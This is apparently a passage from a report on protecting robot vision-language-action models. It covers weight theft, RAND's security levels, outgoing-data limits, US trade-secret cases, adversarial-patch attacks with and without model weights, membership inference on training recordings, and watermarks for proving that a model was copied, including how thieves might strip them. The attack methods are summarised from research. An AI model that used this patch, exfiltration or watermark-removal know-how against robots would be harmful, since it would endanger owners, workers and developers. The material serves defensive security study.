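Suppose the packing robot's developer trains a new VLA with 3 billion weights. The training cluster, a group of linked GPU servers, saves a checkpoint (a snapshot of the unfinished model) every few hours so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. With Adam, a common training algorithm, a checkpoint typically contains three 4-byte numbers per weight: the weight itself and two running averages that Adam uses to adjust it. Each checkpoint is therefore 36 GB, and a run that saves 100 of them leaves 3.6 TB in the checkpoint store. The last few are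 nearly as good as the finished model, so a thief could take any of them instead.

Engineers copy promising checkpoints to workstations beside the test robots. A build server then converts the weights of the best one to 8-bit integers, compiles the model for the robot's computer and sends a package of about 3 GB to an update server. The backup system, the company that rents out the GPUs, or a contractor who adapts the robot to one warehouse may also hold copies.

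The update server is the most exposed of these machines because every robot has to reach it, and weak package encryption like Unitree's adds to the exposure. But a package from the server is no more useful to a thief than the file on the robot. A full-precision checkpoint is more useful, because the thief can keep training the model, adapt it to a different arm and compile it for any chip. The training code and recordings are often on the same network, and a competitor who also gets those can train the next version.

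*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on weights, partly because the architecture is harder to protect, since many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. Someone could also overhear it. US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights or source code.

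### What people have taken

Most of the well-documented disputes involve departing employees, and most concern designs or source code instead of trained networks.

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, sued Uber in 2017. Waymo alleged that its former engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files, 9.7 GB in total, before founding a company that Uber bought. The files included circuit-board designs for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Uber settled for $245 million before the fifth day of testimony, according to World IP Review's *Tesla settles Proception dispute as robotics tensions rise*, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used the designs. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one file, an internal document that tracked the self-driving project's progress. President Trump pardoned him in 2021.

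In 2019, Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, who had worked on its Autopilot driving software, alleging that he copied more than 300,000 files and folders of source code before joining the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Cao admitted uploading source code to his personal iCloud account while he worked at Tesla, but denied stealing it. He settled in 2021 and paid Tesla an undisclosed sum, and no court ruled on whether Xpeng received the code. Tesla also settled a case over Dojo, its computer for training AI. Free Malaysia Today's *Tesla settles with engineer accused of taking AI trade secrets* (2023) reports that the engineer agreed to pay and that the terms were confidential.

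In June 2025, Tesla (2025) sued Jay Li, who had worked on hand sensors for its humanoid robot Optimus, and Proception, the start-up he co-founded. Tesla alleged that he downloaded sensor diagrams, specifications and modelling files for the hand's actuators (the parts that move it). It also alleged that he opened source code, a supplier list and a 353-slide presentation on touch sensing. The modelling files appear to be engineering models of the mechanism, and Tesla's dated list of what he took or opened doesn't include a trained network.

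Tesla's complaint contained no direct evidence that Proception used the files. Tesla inferred this from how soon Proception announced a working hand, less than six months after its founding, and from similar movements in a video. The two sides settled and Tesla dropped the case in June 2026. The Next Web's *A former Tesla Optimus engineer settled a trade secret lawsuit* (2026) reports no terms and no admission, so Tesla's account remains an allegation.

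In January 2026, a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He took more than 2,000 pages about chips and data-centre systems, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*, which does not mention model weights. In 2017, a civil jury found that Huawei had misappropriated secrets about Tappy, a T-Mobile robot that tests phones by tapping their screens, but awarded no damages for the misappropriation. US prosecutors were still pursuing Huawei over Tappy's specifications in September 2026, according to The Star's *Huawei accused of stealing robot tech* (2026).

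Trained weights of language models have leaked from copies that developers deliberately shared. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. A robot developer that sends an on-board model to outside testers takes a similar risk.

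### RAND's attack categories and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, sorted into nine categories. Four categories are mainly ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing stolen credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy of the weights with weaker protection. Supply-chain attacks start at a company the developer relies on, such as the maker of its simulator. Human intelligence includes bribing or blackmailing an employee and getting a spy hired. Unauthorised physical access ranges from planting a small device to an armed break-in. AI-specific attacks include copying a model from its answers, and side channels come under "nontrivial access to data or networks".

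RAND also defines five security levels (SLs), each based on the kind of attacker it should be able to stop. The last column gives examples for the packing robot's developer.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist trying common passwords |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | A hacker who scans the internet and finds an unpatched update server |
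| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | An engineer who is about to join a competitor |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | An intelligence agency collecting robot software |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same agency with this VLA as a main target |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached only SL2, so a developer worried about its own staff needs at least SL3. At SL3, employees use the weights through software that makes copying difficult, several people must approve sensitive access, and people and software monitor for unusual activity. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

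The levels are guidance, and companies can't be certified as meeting them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI after RAND's report, the speaker estimates that most leading AI labs are between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This is one person's impression, since the labs don't publish their levels, and it doesn't cover robot start-ups. A company with ten engineers will find SL3 hard to reach because nearly everyone there needs access to nearly everything.

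### Limits on outgoing data

RAND assumes that the models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Anthropic used this advantage in May 2025, when it introduced limits on outgoing network traffic as part of stricter protection for its weights. Robot policies are much smaller. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the 6 GB VLA takes

6 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 0.1 gigabits per second = 480 seconds, or 8 minutes.

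The table compares this with a limit of 1 GB per day on all data leaving the servers without special approval. The large language model's size is illustrative. The LoRA file holds the fine-tuning additions for 200 matrices of the size used earlier.

| File | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 GB per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 2 TB | 44 hours | 5.5 years |
| VLA, 16-bit weights | 6 GB | 8 minutes | 6 days |
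| LoRA file for a public VLA | 26 MB | 2 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Movement network for the G1 | 22 MB | 2 seconds | 32 minutes |
| Walking controller | 0.76 MB | 0.06 seconds | 66 seconds |

Under the limit, security staff would have 5.5 years to notice the theft of the language model, but less than a week for the VLA. To make stealing the VLA take 5.5 years, the developer would have to lower the limit to 3 MB per day, which one photograph could use up. For the walking controller, the limit would have to be 380 bytes per day. A thief can also shrink the file first. Removing the running averages and storing the weights in 16 bits reduces the 36 GB checkpoint to 6 GB, and using 8-bit weights instead reduces it to 3 GB.

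Legitimate traffic makes it harder to set a limit on outgoing data. Sending a 3 GB update to 50 robots takes 150 GB, so the update server needs an exemption, and a thief who controls that server can use the exemption to send out the model file. An employee can also avoid the network by copying the file to a phone.

Data transfer limits protect the training recordings much better than the policy itself. If three cameras produce 2 megabits per second each, 10,000 hours of robot work fill 27 TB. Copying that much data would take 25 days at the connection's full speed of 100 megabits per second, or 74 years under a limit of 1 GB per day. A thief may therefore copy the policy in an afternoon without getting most of the data needed to build a better one.

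### Access, approval, logs and fewer copies

Access control should let employees open only the files they need. Tesla described such a rule in its complaint against Li, but if the allegations are right, the company's software didn't enforce it. Tesla alleged that Li kept opening files about the hand for ten weeks after moving to an unrelated team. He allegedly opened some of them in a phone's web browser, which Tesla's policy prohibited but its systems evidently allowed.

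Removing access when someone leaves can fail too. Apple alleged in a July 2026 lawsuit that a former engineer used a software bug to reach its file servers while working at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*. The files included hardware designs and testing procedures. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

Two-person approval prevents one employee from exporting a model alone. It works best for rare actions, but robot engineers often load new checkpoints onto test robots. If 20 engineers each do this five times a day, their colleagues have to approve 100 requests a day and will probably stop reading them carefully. The developer could require approval only for copies that leave the laboratory, but then every test robot holds a copy that one person can access alone. Two employees can also work together to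 get around the rule. Apple alleges that a colleague who still worked there helped the former engineer obtain information.

Logs record who opened which file and when. Tesla used its records to reconstruct Li's last day, including his final access at 8:55 pm, but it filed the lawsuit nine months later, so the logs provided evidence but didn't prevent the alleged theft. Automatic alerts could flag copying sooner, but alerts based on file size might miss a 22 MB policy, which is no larger than many slide presentations. A thief can also disguise the contents. Prosecutors alleged that Ding pasted Google's information into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saved it as PDF files before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

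The other controls are easier to apply when there are fewer copies of the model, and RAND recommends keeping weights on a few monitored servers from SL2 onwards. The developer can delete old checkpoints and let engineers run a model on a server without giving them read access to its file. But if 500 robots run the policy on board, 500 copies are outside the developer's control. The strictest rules at headquarters then mainly protect the full-precision weights, training code and recordings.

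### Trade-secret law

The main US law for such cases, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The controls above therefore matter in court even when they fail to prevent theft. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly.

That can be difficult when the defendant is the thief's new employer. Elon Musk's xAI said a former researcher had admitted in writing to stealing secrets to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). But a judge dismissed xAI's separate case against OpenAI in February 2026. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains that under California law, possessing a secret isn't misappropriation, and a court won't assume that employees will inevitably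 use what they know in a similar new job.

xAI tried again with the claim that the researcher had revealed its training methods in a recruitment presentation. The judge dismissed the case for good in June, partly because passively receiving a secret doesn't count as acquiring it, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*. OpenAI then asked for more than $1 million in legal fees. A robot developer would face the same problem if a former engineer took a policy to a competitor: it would have to show that the competitor sought the file or used it. A watermark could help to prove use, but somebody has to put it in the model before the theft.

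Suing also can't make public information secret. If the developer fine-tuned an open VLA, the law can protect only the developer's private changes. If a thief posts the weights online, a court can't recover every copy.

The law also treats theft from a server differently from taking a robot apart. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a trade secret, so a customer who lawfully bought a robot and extracted its policy might have a defence, unless the purchase contract forbade it. An employee who copies a checkpoint to a personal account without permission can't use that defence.

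## What an attacker gains from having the model

A stolen model is useful to an attacker only if it lets them do something they couldn't do without it, or do it more easily. Even without the model, a competitor can record its own demonstrations, a saboteur can cover the robot's camera, and a snoop can watch the robot at work.

### A cheaper packing robot

A company can fine-tune an open model on its own demonstrations instead of stealing a packing policy, and the computing is cheap. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA on sets of 190 to 226 simulated demonstrations. Fine-tuning on each set took 17 to 28 hours on four A100 graphics cards, which would cost $136 to $224 at an assumed $2 per card per hour.

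The recordings cost more, and their price depends on how much the robot has to learn. If a robot and its operator cost $50 an hour, 200 two-minute demonstrations take just under seven hours and cost about $330, while 10,000 hours of varied work cost $500,000. A thief who records the victim model's outputs saves the operator's wages but still needs robot time. If the robot alone costs $15 an hour, 10,000 hours cost $150,000, plus any query fees.

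An attacker can copy the file with one break-in whether the model performs one task or a thousand, so theft saves far more money on a general model than on a narrow skill. The prices are invented, but a narrow skill would be cheap to record at any plausible price.

A stolen policy may not work on a different robot body. Suppose a policy outputs joint angles for an arm with two 30 cm links, and it straightens the arm to reach a mug 60 cm away. An arm with two 35 cm links reaches 70 cm at the same angles, so its gripper ends up 10 cm past the mug. A policy that outputs gripper movements in centimetres avoids this error, because the robot's own controller works out the angles. But Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *VLA-Hijack* that a VLA's actions depend on the robot's shape and on the training data.

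Fu and colleagues also argue that a VLA has to find its own arm in the camera image before it can plan a movement. When they pasted an ordinary picture of a robot arm into the view, OpenVLA's failure rate on one group of simulated tasks rose from 16.0% to 66.2%. UniVLA's rose only from 2.4% to 4.8%, so models seem to differ widely in how much they rely on the arm's appearance. A policy that relies on it heavily might fail on an arm that looks different, although they did not test this.

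If the thief's robot differs from the victim's, more training on it can help, as it did for Google's on-board model. A thief who has only a compiled 8-bit file would do better to buy the same robot as the victim's, which is easy if it is sold at retail.

### Using gradients to mislead a robot

An attacker may want the model so they can make the victim's robot fail. In the experiments below, the attacker puts a small picture, called an adversarial patch, in view of the robot's camera, but can't change the policy, the instruction or the joint readings.

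Suppose a policy reads only two pixels, with brightness p₁ and p₂ between 0 and 1, and moves the gripper 2p₁ − p₂ centimetres to the right. The gradient is (2, −1), so brightening the first pixel by 0.1 moves the gripper 0.2 cm further right, and brightening the second by 0.1 moves it 0.1 cm less far right. An attacker who wants the gripper to go too far right would brighten the first pixel and darken the second.

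In a real VLA the gradient changes with the image, so the attacker adjusts the patch a little, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Training the patch on many different scenes makes it work in more than one of them. A 50 × 50 pixel colour patch contains 7,500 numbers, and an attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient for all of them in one backward pass through the network. An attacker who sees only actions has to either estimate a useful direction by submitting many slightly different patches, or calculate the gradients on a surrogate model and hope that the victim model reacts in the same way.

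### With the weights and without them

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, published in August 2026, compares attackers with and without the model's weights. Its attack, DURA, uses an image generator to keep the patch looking natural. The table gives the average failure rate on LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of simulated robot-arm tasks. The attacked models are OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens.

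| Condition | OpenVLA, patch made on a simulation-trained model | OpenVLA, patch made on a model trained on real recordings | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Harmless patch | 39.5% | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| DURA, actions only | 86.0% | 79.3% | 100% |
| DURA, with weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper calls the patches in the third column "physical", but their failure rates also come from simulation. The attacker in that column made the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained on real recordings and used it against versions trained on the simulated tasks. The 100% figure in that column therefore shows what an attacker can do with the weights of a closely related model.

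Any failed run counts as a success for the attack, including runs that would have failed anyway. A stricter measure is the share of steps in which OpenVLA took the action the attacker wanted. It was 25.0% without a patch, 67.3% with a patch when the attacker saw only actions, and 82.0% with a patch when the attacker had the weights. The weights gave the attacker more control over the robot, but the attacker could get most of that control by seeing only actions.

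This is a recent change. An older attack called TMA made OpenVLA fail in 99.8% of runs when the attacker had the weights. When the researchers adapted it to work from actions alone, it reached 42.3%, barely more than the harmless patch. An owner who looked only at TMA could have concluded that keeping the weights secret prevented most of the damage.

Having the weights still saves an attacker many queries. By default, DURA makes 204,800 queries per patch if it sees only actions, which would take more than 28 hours at two calls a second. In one test, limiting it to 12,800 queries reduced its success from 100% to 49%. With the weights, the attack took minutes on one graphics card and sent the owner no queries. A stolen file would help a visitor to the warehouse much more than a customer of a hosted model, because the customer could make the queries with stored images and no robot, while the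 visitor couldn't make them.

The researchers also printed a patch and showed it to a real Franka arm that was putting bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back. They give no success rate for this test, so it shows only that a printed patch can work.

An attacker who can place a patch beside a robot could usually cover its camera instead. The patch is more useful to an attacker who can't go near the robot or doesn't want the attack noticed. It might reach a packing robot's table as part of a product's label.

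### Surrogates that nobody has to steal

An attacker can download a public relative of the victim model instead of stealing the victim. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, made a patch using an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on the LIBERO tasks called Long. They then tried it on other models in simulation:

| Victim | Relation to the surrogate | Success without patch | Success with patch |
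|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, in the paper's white-box test | Same model | 76.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model trained on all four task groups | Built on OpenVLA | 98.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each group | Built on OpenVLA | 97.00% | 43.50% |
| π0 | Different design and training data | 92.00% | 86.00% |

The fall from 98.25% to 5.75% therefore came from attacking a victim in the same model family as the surrogate. Against π0, the same method caused only 24 more failures in 400 runs.

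Training data also mattered within the family. Among the separately trained models, success fell from 94% to 3% on the Long tasks, which the surrogate had also learned, and from 98% to between 43% and 66% on the other three groups. When Lu and colleagues used an OpenVLA model trained on real recordings as the surrogate, the victim trained on all four groups still succeeded in 40.25% of runs.

Patches transfer because related models describe images in similar ways. Lu and colleagues compared the internal numbers, or features, that two models calculated from the same images. A single linear formula predicted about 65% of the variation in one model's features from the other's. If such a formula holds, a patch that shifts the surrogate's features by Δz shifts the victim's by Δg, where

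‖Δg‖ ≥ σ‖Δz‖ − ε

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the formula can scale a change, and ε limits the part that it doesn't explain. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 2, a shift of 10 in the surrogate produces a shift of at least 3 in the victim. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because two models can match well on average while σ is close to zero, and a shift in features doesn't always change the action.

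Fu and colleagues attacked the features that represent the robot's own arm, reasoning that every VLA needs them. They tested patches on four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA, one for each group of LIBERO tasks, for a total of 12 victim models. The table shows the range of failure rates within each family, and the rows with a patch exclude the surrogate.

| Surrogate | OpenVLA victims | UniVLA victims | CronusVLA victims |
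|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 16.0–45.2% | 2.4–7.0% | 4.2–13.8% |
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 99.6–100% | 25.2–100% | 12.4–28.2% |
| UniVLA, Object tasks | 90.2–99.8% | 71.2–97.6% | 13.2–24.8% |
| UniVLA, Goal tasks | 62.8–92.6% | 52.8–100% | 8.2–20.8% |

Two surrogates with the same architecture gave quite different results. The average failure rate across all the other victims was 64.35% with the UniVLA Object model as the surrogate and 53.00% with the UniVLA Goal model. Having the victim's own weights wasn't always best. The Goal model failed in 63.8% of runs with a patch made on its own weights, but in 78.0% with a patch made on the Object model. This probably reflects the method, which doesn't aim for a particular action, more than the value of weights in general, since DURA reached 100% when it had the victim's weights.

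None of the surrogates worked well against CronusVLA, and the patch from Lu and colleagues barely affected π0. Stealing the model should therefore help most when the victim has an unusual private design and the attacker can't query it. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can probably do much of the damage with the public version. The π0-FAST result suggests that an attacker who can query the victim freely may gain little from the weights except speed and secrecy.

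A surrogate trained on the victim's answers might be more useful for attacks than an open related model, but less useful than the stolen file. Behzadan and Hsu sabotaged CartPole policies using rough copies, but the VLA experiments here did not use extracted copies. Owners can't rely on simple image filters to stop adversarial patches. Even after heavy JPEG compression, DURA made OpenVLA fail in 90% of runs and π0-FAST in all of them.

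### Was this recording in the training data?

Training recordings may show a customer's home, a patient or a confidential production line. An attacker who already has a recording can use membership inference to test whether the model was trained on it, which could reveal, for example, that a particular hospital supplied data. Membership inference can't produce footage the attacker has never seen.

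Peng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0-FAST on half of each LIBERO dataset and kept the other half for comparison. Their simplest attack gives the model an image and instruction from a recording and compares the model's action with the recorded one. If the robot moved 3.0 cm in the recording, a prediction of 2.99 cm suggests that the model was trained on that example, while 2.6 cm suggests that it wasn't.

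They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random training example gets a higher score than a random one not used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Evidence | What the attacker needs | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in one action | Image, instruction and recorded action; the model's action | 0.9233 | 0.9731 |
| Probability of the recorded action | Image, instruction and recorded action; the model's token probabilities | 0.8086 | 0.9998 |
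| Smoothness of the actions over a whole recording | All the images and the instruction; the model's actions | 0.9989 | 0.55–0.66 |

The smoothness test doesn't need the recorded actions, so a video with the right instruction could be enough to run it. The test was nearly perfect on OpenVLA but not much better than guessing on π0-FAST. Averaging the action errors over a whole recording worked better on both, with an AUC of 1.0000 for OpenVLA and 0.9733 for π0-FAST.

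The results also depend on the instruction. One test, which measures how confident the model is in its own action, had an average AUC of 0.8421 on OpenVLA with the original instruction. With a generic question instead, the test performed close to guessing.

For OpenVLA, an attacker who sees only actions can do better than one who uses the probability test. For π0-FAST, having the weights helps considerably when false alarms must be rare, because they let an attacker calculate the probabilities. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probability test found 95% of the training examples, while the single-action test found about 29%.

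False alarms matter because most recordings that an attacker tests may not have been in the training set. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 were. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the single-action test on OpenVLA finds 70% of training examples, so it would identify about seven of the 10 and wrongly flag about ten others. The experiment used equal numbers of training and non-training examples, which hides this problem.

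VLAs seem to leak more about their training data than models that only produce text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC above 0.8 on LLaVA when combining evidence from five samples. Peng and colleagues reached 0.92 with one sample from a VLA. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough. A plausible reason for the gap is that developers often train VLAs by making many passes over a few hundred demonstrations, which encourages memorisation. Peng and colleagues did not test the much larger datasets used for a base model, so the results may not apply there.

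The study found no defence that worked well without lowering task success. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them reduced the leak but sharply reduced task success. Randomly switching off parts of the network during each call lowered the AUC to 0.7216 while the robot still completed 67.2% of its tasks. Stopping training early doesn't help much because the leak appears as the robot learns. After 1,000 training steps, OpenVLA succeeded in 60% of tasks and the AUC was already 0.80.

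### What a personalised policy reveals

Somebody who steals a policy can also learn about its user by running it. If a household has taught its robot to leave out nuts and cut food into small pieces, anyone with the fine-tuned model can ask for a meal in a simulator and see both preferences. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) warn about this kind of leak in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*. They don't measure how much an attacker can learn from an ordinary fine-tuned policy, but some leakage is to be expected because the owner fine-tuned the robot to act on these preferences.

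A visitor could learn some of the same things by watching the real robot, but the stolen policy lets the thief try thousands of situations, including rare ones, without the household noticing.

Christie and colleagues propose a defence called PRoP, in which each user has a secret key, such as a password. A small network turns the key into multipliers for numbers inside the policy. For example, a neuron that adds the features 2 and 5 normally gives 7. If the key produces the multipliers 0.5 and −0.2, the neuron instead gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the robot behaves differently. Training makes the policy follow the user's preferences with the right key and behave like the general model with a wrong key or none.

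The researchers tested this with 12 people who ordered sandwiches from a UR-10 robot arm. They tried each policy with the user's key, a random key and a key that differed from the user's by one bit. PRoP leaked significantly less than one of the two alternative designs. In a separate simulation with image classifiers, a single network handled about 16 users before performance began to fall.

This should stop a guest from asking the robot for its owner's usual sandwich, but it seems weaker against a thief who has the files. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys, of which there are about 4.3 billion. A computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in 72 minutes, and the thief could look for any key that made the robot depart from its general behaviour. The simulations used 128-bit keys, which are too numerous to try, but a short password would still be easy to guess.

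Homomorphic encryption would be safer, but Christie and colleagues found that it could make a network up to 10 million times slower. At that speed, a 300-millisecond answer would take about 35 days.

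## Proving that a robot runs a copied model

Suppose the packing robot's developer sees a rival's robot at a trade fair and suspects it runs a stolen copy of the VLA. The developer could compare the weights directly if it had the rival's model file, but the rival has no reason to hand that over without a court order. The developer may have only a video of the robot, or at best a log of its motor commands.

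Similar movements are weak evidence of copying, because good policies for the same task tend to act alike. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried a conventional fingerprinting test, which compares two models' responses to the same inputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a fine-tuned descendant of the protected VLA scored 0.9989 for similarity to the original, while two models that did not descend from it scored 0.9979 and 0.9983. All of them had learned the same simulated tasks, and unrelated designs might differ more. But a developer that fine-tuned a public model would have to distinguish copies of its model from close relatives like these.

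An owner who added a watermark to the model before the theft has something more specific to look for. Behzadan and Hsu proposed an early watermark in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. With their method, the policy responds in a recognisable way to a secret sequence of states. More recent methods put the mark in a VLA's weights, in a robot's movements, or in the random numbers from which a policy generates its actions.

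### A secret trigger in the weights

In GuardVLA, a method by Sun and colleagues, the developer chooses a secret message (010101 in most of their tests) and uses an image-hiding network to add it to every training image as a faint pattern. Fine-tuning the model on these images leaves a trace in its weights. The developer also trains two comparison models, one on unaltered images and one on images containing other messages.

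The developer then trains a detector with two parts. One replaces the VLA's projector, the component that passes image features to the language model. The other replaces the component that outputs actions, and produces a probability instead. Training pushes this probability towards 1 in the marked model and towards 0 in the comparison models. An auditor fits both parts into the suspect model and averages the probability over many images. The detector is absent during normal work, so the trigger can't make the robot move strangely beside a worker.

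Sun and colleagues marked OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter and π0.5. The average probability was at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones. On the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the marked models' success rates were between 2.8 percentage points lower and 3.6 points higher than those of the unmarked models. They then tried to remove the mark from OpenVLA-OFT:

| Attempt | Task success | Detector's average probability |
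|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 100% |
| Reducing the weights to 4 bits | 86.4% | 100% |
| Distillation that starts from the marked weights | 93.2% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning against the detector | 86.6% | 100% |

The distillation row is weaker evidence than it looks because the student began as an exact copy of the marked model and trained for only 400 steps, so it had little chance to lose the mark. A thief who copies a hosted model from its answers has to start from different weights.

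Another of their tests shows how a detector could falsely flag an innocent company's model. When they trained only the part that outputs the probability and left the original projector in place, the detector gave a probability of 98% for an official, unmarked model. Adding the trained projector reduced this to 0.01%. But the study included only a few unmarked models, and repeating a test hundreds of times on the same model is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on an unrelated one.

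The method also needs more access than a customer normally has, because the auditor has to run the suspect model's components separately. The detector's parts wouldn't fit a model whose components have different dimensions. Marking the model took about 228 GPU-hours in each of the three fine-tuning runs, and a developer who wanted a different message for each customer would have to fine-tune it again each time.

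### A frequency pattern in the movements

Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, designed a mark that an owner can read from outside the robot. It works with policies that add some randomness to their actions:

action = average action + spread × noise

A robot's policy might, for example, choose a speed with an average of 0.50 metres per second and a spread of 0.05. An ordinary policy draws the random variation around that average, called noise, independently at every step. The CoNoCo method instead uses a secret key to generate a noise sequence that varies mostly within a chosen frequency band. The noise at any single step has the same distribution as in the ordinary policy, but successive values are related.

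To look for the mark, the owner regenerates the sequence and compares it with the recorded movement. A video doesn't show exactly how often the policy makes a decision, so the detector stretches the sequence to many possible speeds and keeps the best match. It measures the match by coherency, which works like a correlation calculated separately for each frequency. A robot's weight and motors may weaken or delay a vibration, but as long as they always do so in the same way, the coherency stays the same. Other movements and camera noise reduce it:

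coherency² = S/(S + 1)

Here S is the power of the mark divided by the power of everything else at that frequency. The coherency is 0.71 if the two are equal and 0.30 if the mark has a tenth of the power of everything else.

Amir and colleagues tested this on a RoboMaster, a small wheeled robot that drove to random targets while motion-capture cameras tracked it. They made 40 recordings, each 50 seconds long and covering about 1,000 decisions. They also tested simulated robots, including a two-legged runner, using rendered video. Detection was nearly perfect in the simulated tasks, and using a wrong key did not reveal the mark.

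The experiments used fixed cameras with a full view of the robot, which may not be possible in a busy warehouse. A policy that always outputs its average action has no noise to carry the mark. The experiments also used policies trained by reinforcement learning and did not test a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

A thief could try to filter the pattern out. Amir and colleagues report that adding noise or jamming CoNoCo's secret band either made the robot worse or left the mark detectable. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests its own simpler mark, a sine wave added to the actions at 1 to 2 Hz. Removing frequencies between 0.8 and 2.2 Hz changed the actions only modestly, but single-run detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 17% on π0.5 and from 95% to 18% on the robot model LingBot-VA. CoNoCo's mark may be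 harder to find because its band is secret and its signal is irregular, but anyone who finds the band could try the same filter.

### A keyed random seed

Liu and colleagues instead put their own mark in the seed, z, the list of random numbers that many VLAs refine into an action chunk. Each number normally comes from a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The owner marks a chunk in three steps:

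1. A generator takes the owner's secret key, the episode's number and the chunk's number, and produces a reference list r that is as long as z.
2. The owner's software mixes the two lists: z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r, where β sets the strength of the mark.
3. The policy turns z′ into actions in the usual way.

With β = 0.2, an ordinary number of 1.0 and a reference number of −0.5 combine to give 0.98 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.88. The software marks at most five chunks per episode, and the key also determines which chunks it marks.

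The mixed numbers have the same distribution as ordinary ones. A weighted sum of two independent normal numbers is also normal, and here its mean is √(1 − β²) × 0 + β × 0 = 0 and its variance is (1 − β²) × 1 + β² × 1 = 1. Someone without the key therefore can't tell r from ordinary random numbers by examining a single seed.

To check a suspect robot, the owner records the commands that reach its motors and works backwards. The owner's computer tries a seed, runs it through the owner's copy of the model and compares the predicted actions with the recorded ones. It then adjusts the seed step by step to minimise

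‖predicted actions − recorded actions‖²/(2σ²) + (λ/2) × ‖z‖²

The first term favours seeds that reproduce the recorded actions, and σ is the expected size of the measurement error. The second term, weighted by λ, favours seeds that a normal distribution would be likely to produce. This term is needed because many seeds fit the recording. For each action, π0.5 outputs 32 numbers, but a one-armed robot may use only seven of them. The prediction also depends on the camera images, instruction and joint readings, so the owner needs these as well as the commands.

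Suppose the owner recovers z′ perfectly, β is 0.2 and the seed has 1,600 numbers (for example, 50 actions with 32 numbers each). The owner multiplies each number in z′ by the matching number in r and averages the products. Since z and r are unrelated and the average of r² is 1, the expected result is 0.2. With a wrong key, the expected result is 0 and the standard deviation is 1/√1,600 = 0.025, so the right key's expected result is eight standard deviations above chance.

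Real estimates are much rougher. If the estimated seed has a correlation of 0.1 with the true one, the expected result shrinks to 0.02, or 0.8 standard deviations. The owner can compensate by adding the scores from several rollouts (complete attempts at a task). Over 16 rollouts, the signal grows 16-fold but the chance variation only fourfold, so the expected total is 3.2 standard deviations. At a 1% false-positive rate, the owner would detect the mark in about 6% of single rollouts and 81% of groups of 16.

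In their main tests, Liu and colleagues set β to 1, so the reference completely replaced the ordinary noise. The distribution is still right for a new reference. But if a customer could send the same images twice with the same episode number, the marked chunks would be identical and the others would vary, so the owner has to refuse repeated episode numbers. Liu and colleagues describe the reference in these tests as four tones between 1 and 2 Hz. The numbers in such a pattern depend on one another, but the proof assumes independent numbers, so the proof may not fully cover the version they tested.

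### How well the seed mark works

Liu and colleagues tested π0.5 and LingBot-VA on simulated one-armed (LIBERO-10) and two-armed (RoboTwin) robots. LingBot-VA first predicts how the scene will change and then works out the actions. To set the threshold, the researchers scored 32 wrong keys on the same recordings. The last two columns show how often they detected the mark from 16 rollouts at a 1% false-positive rate.

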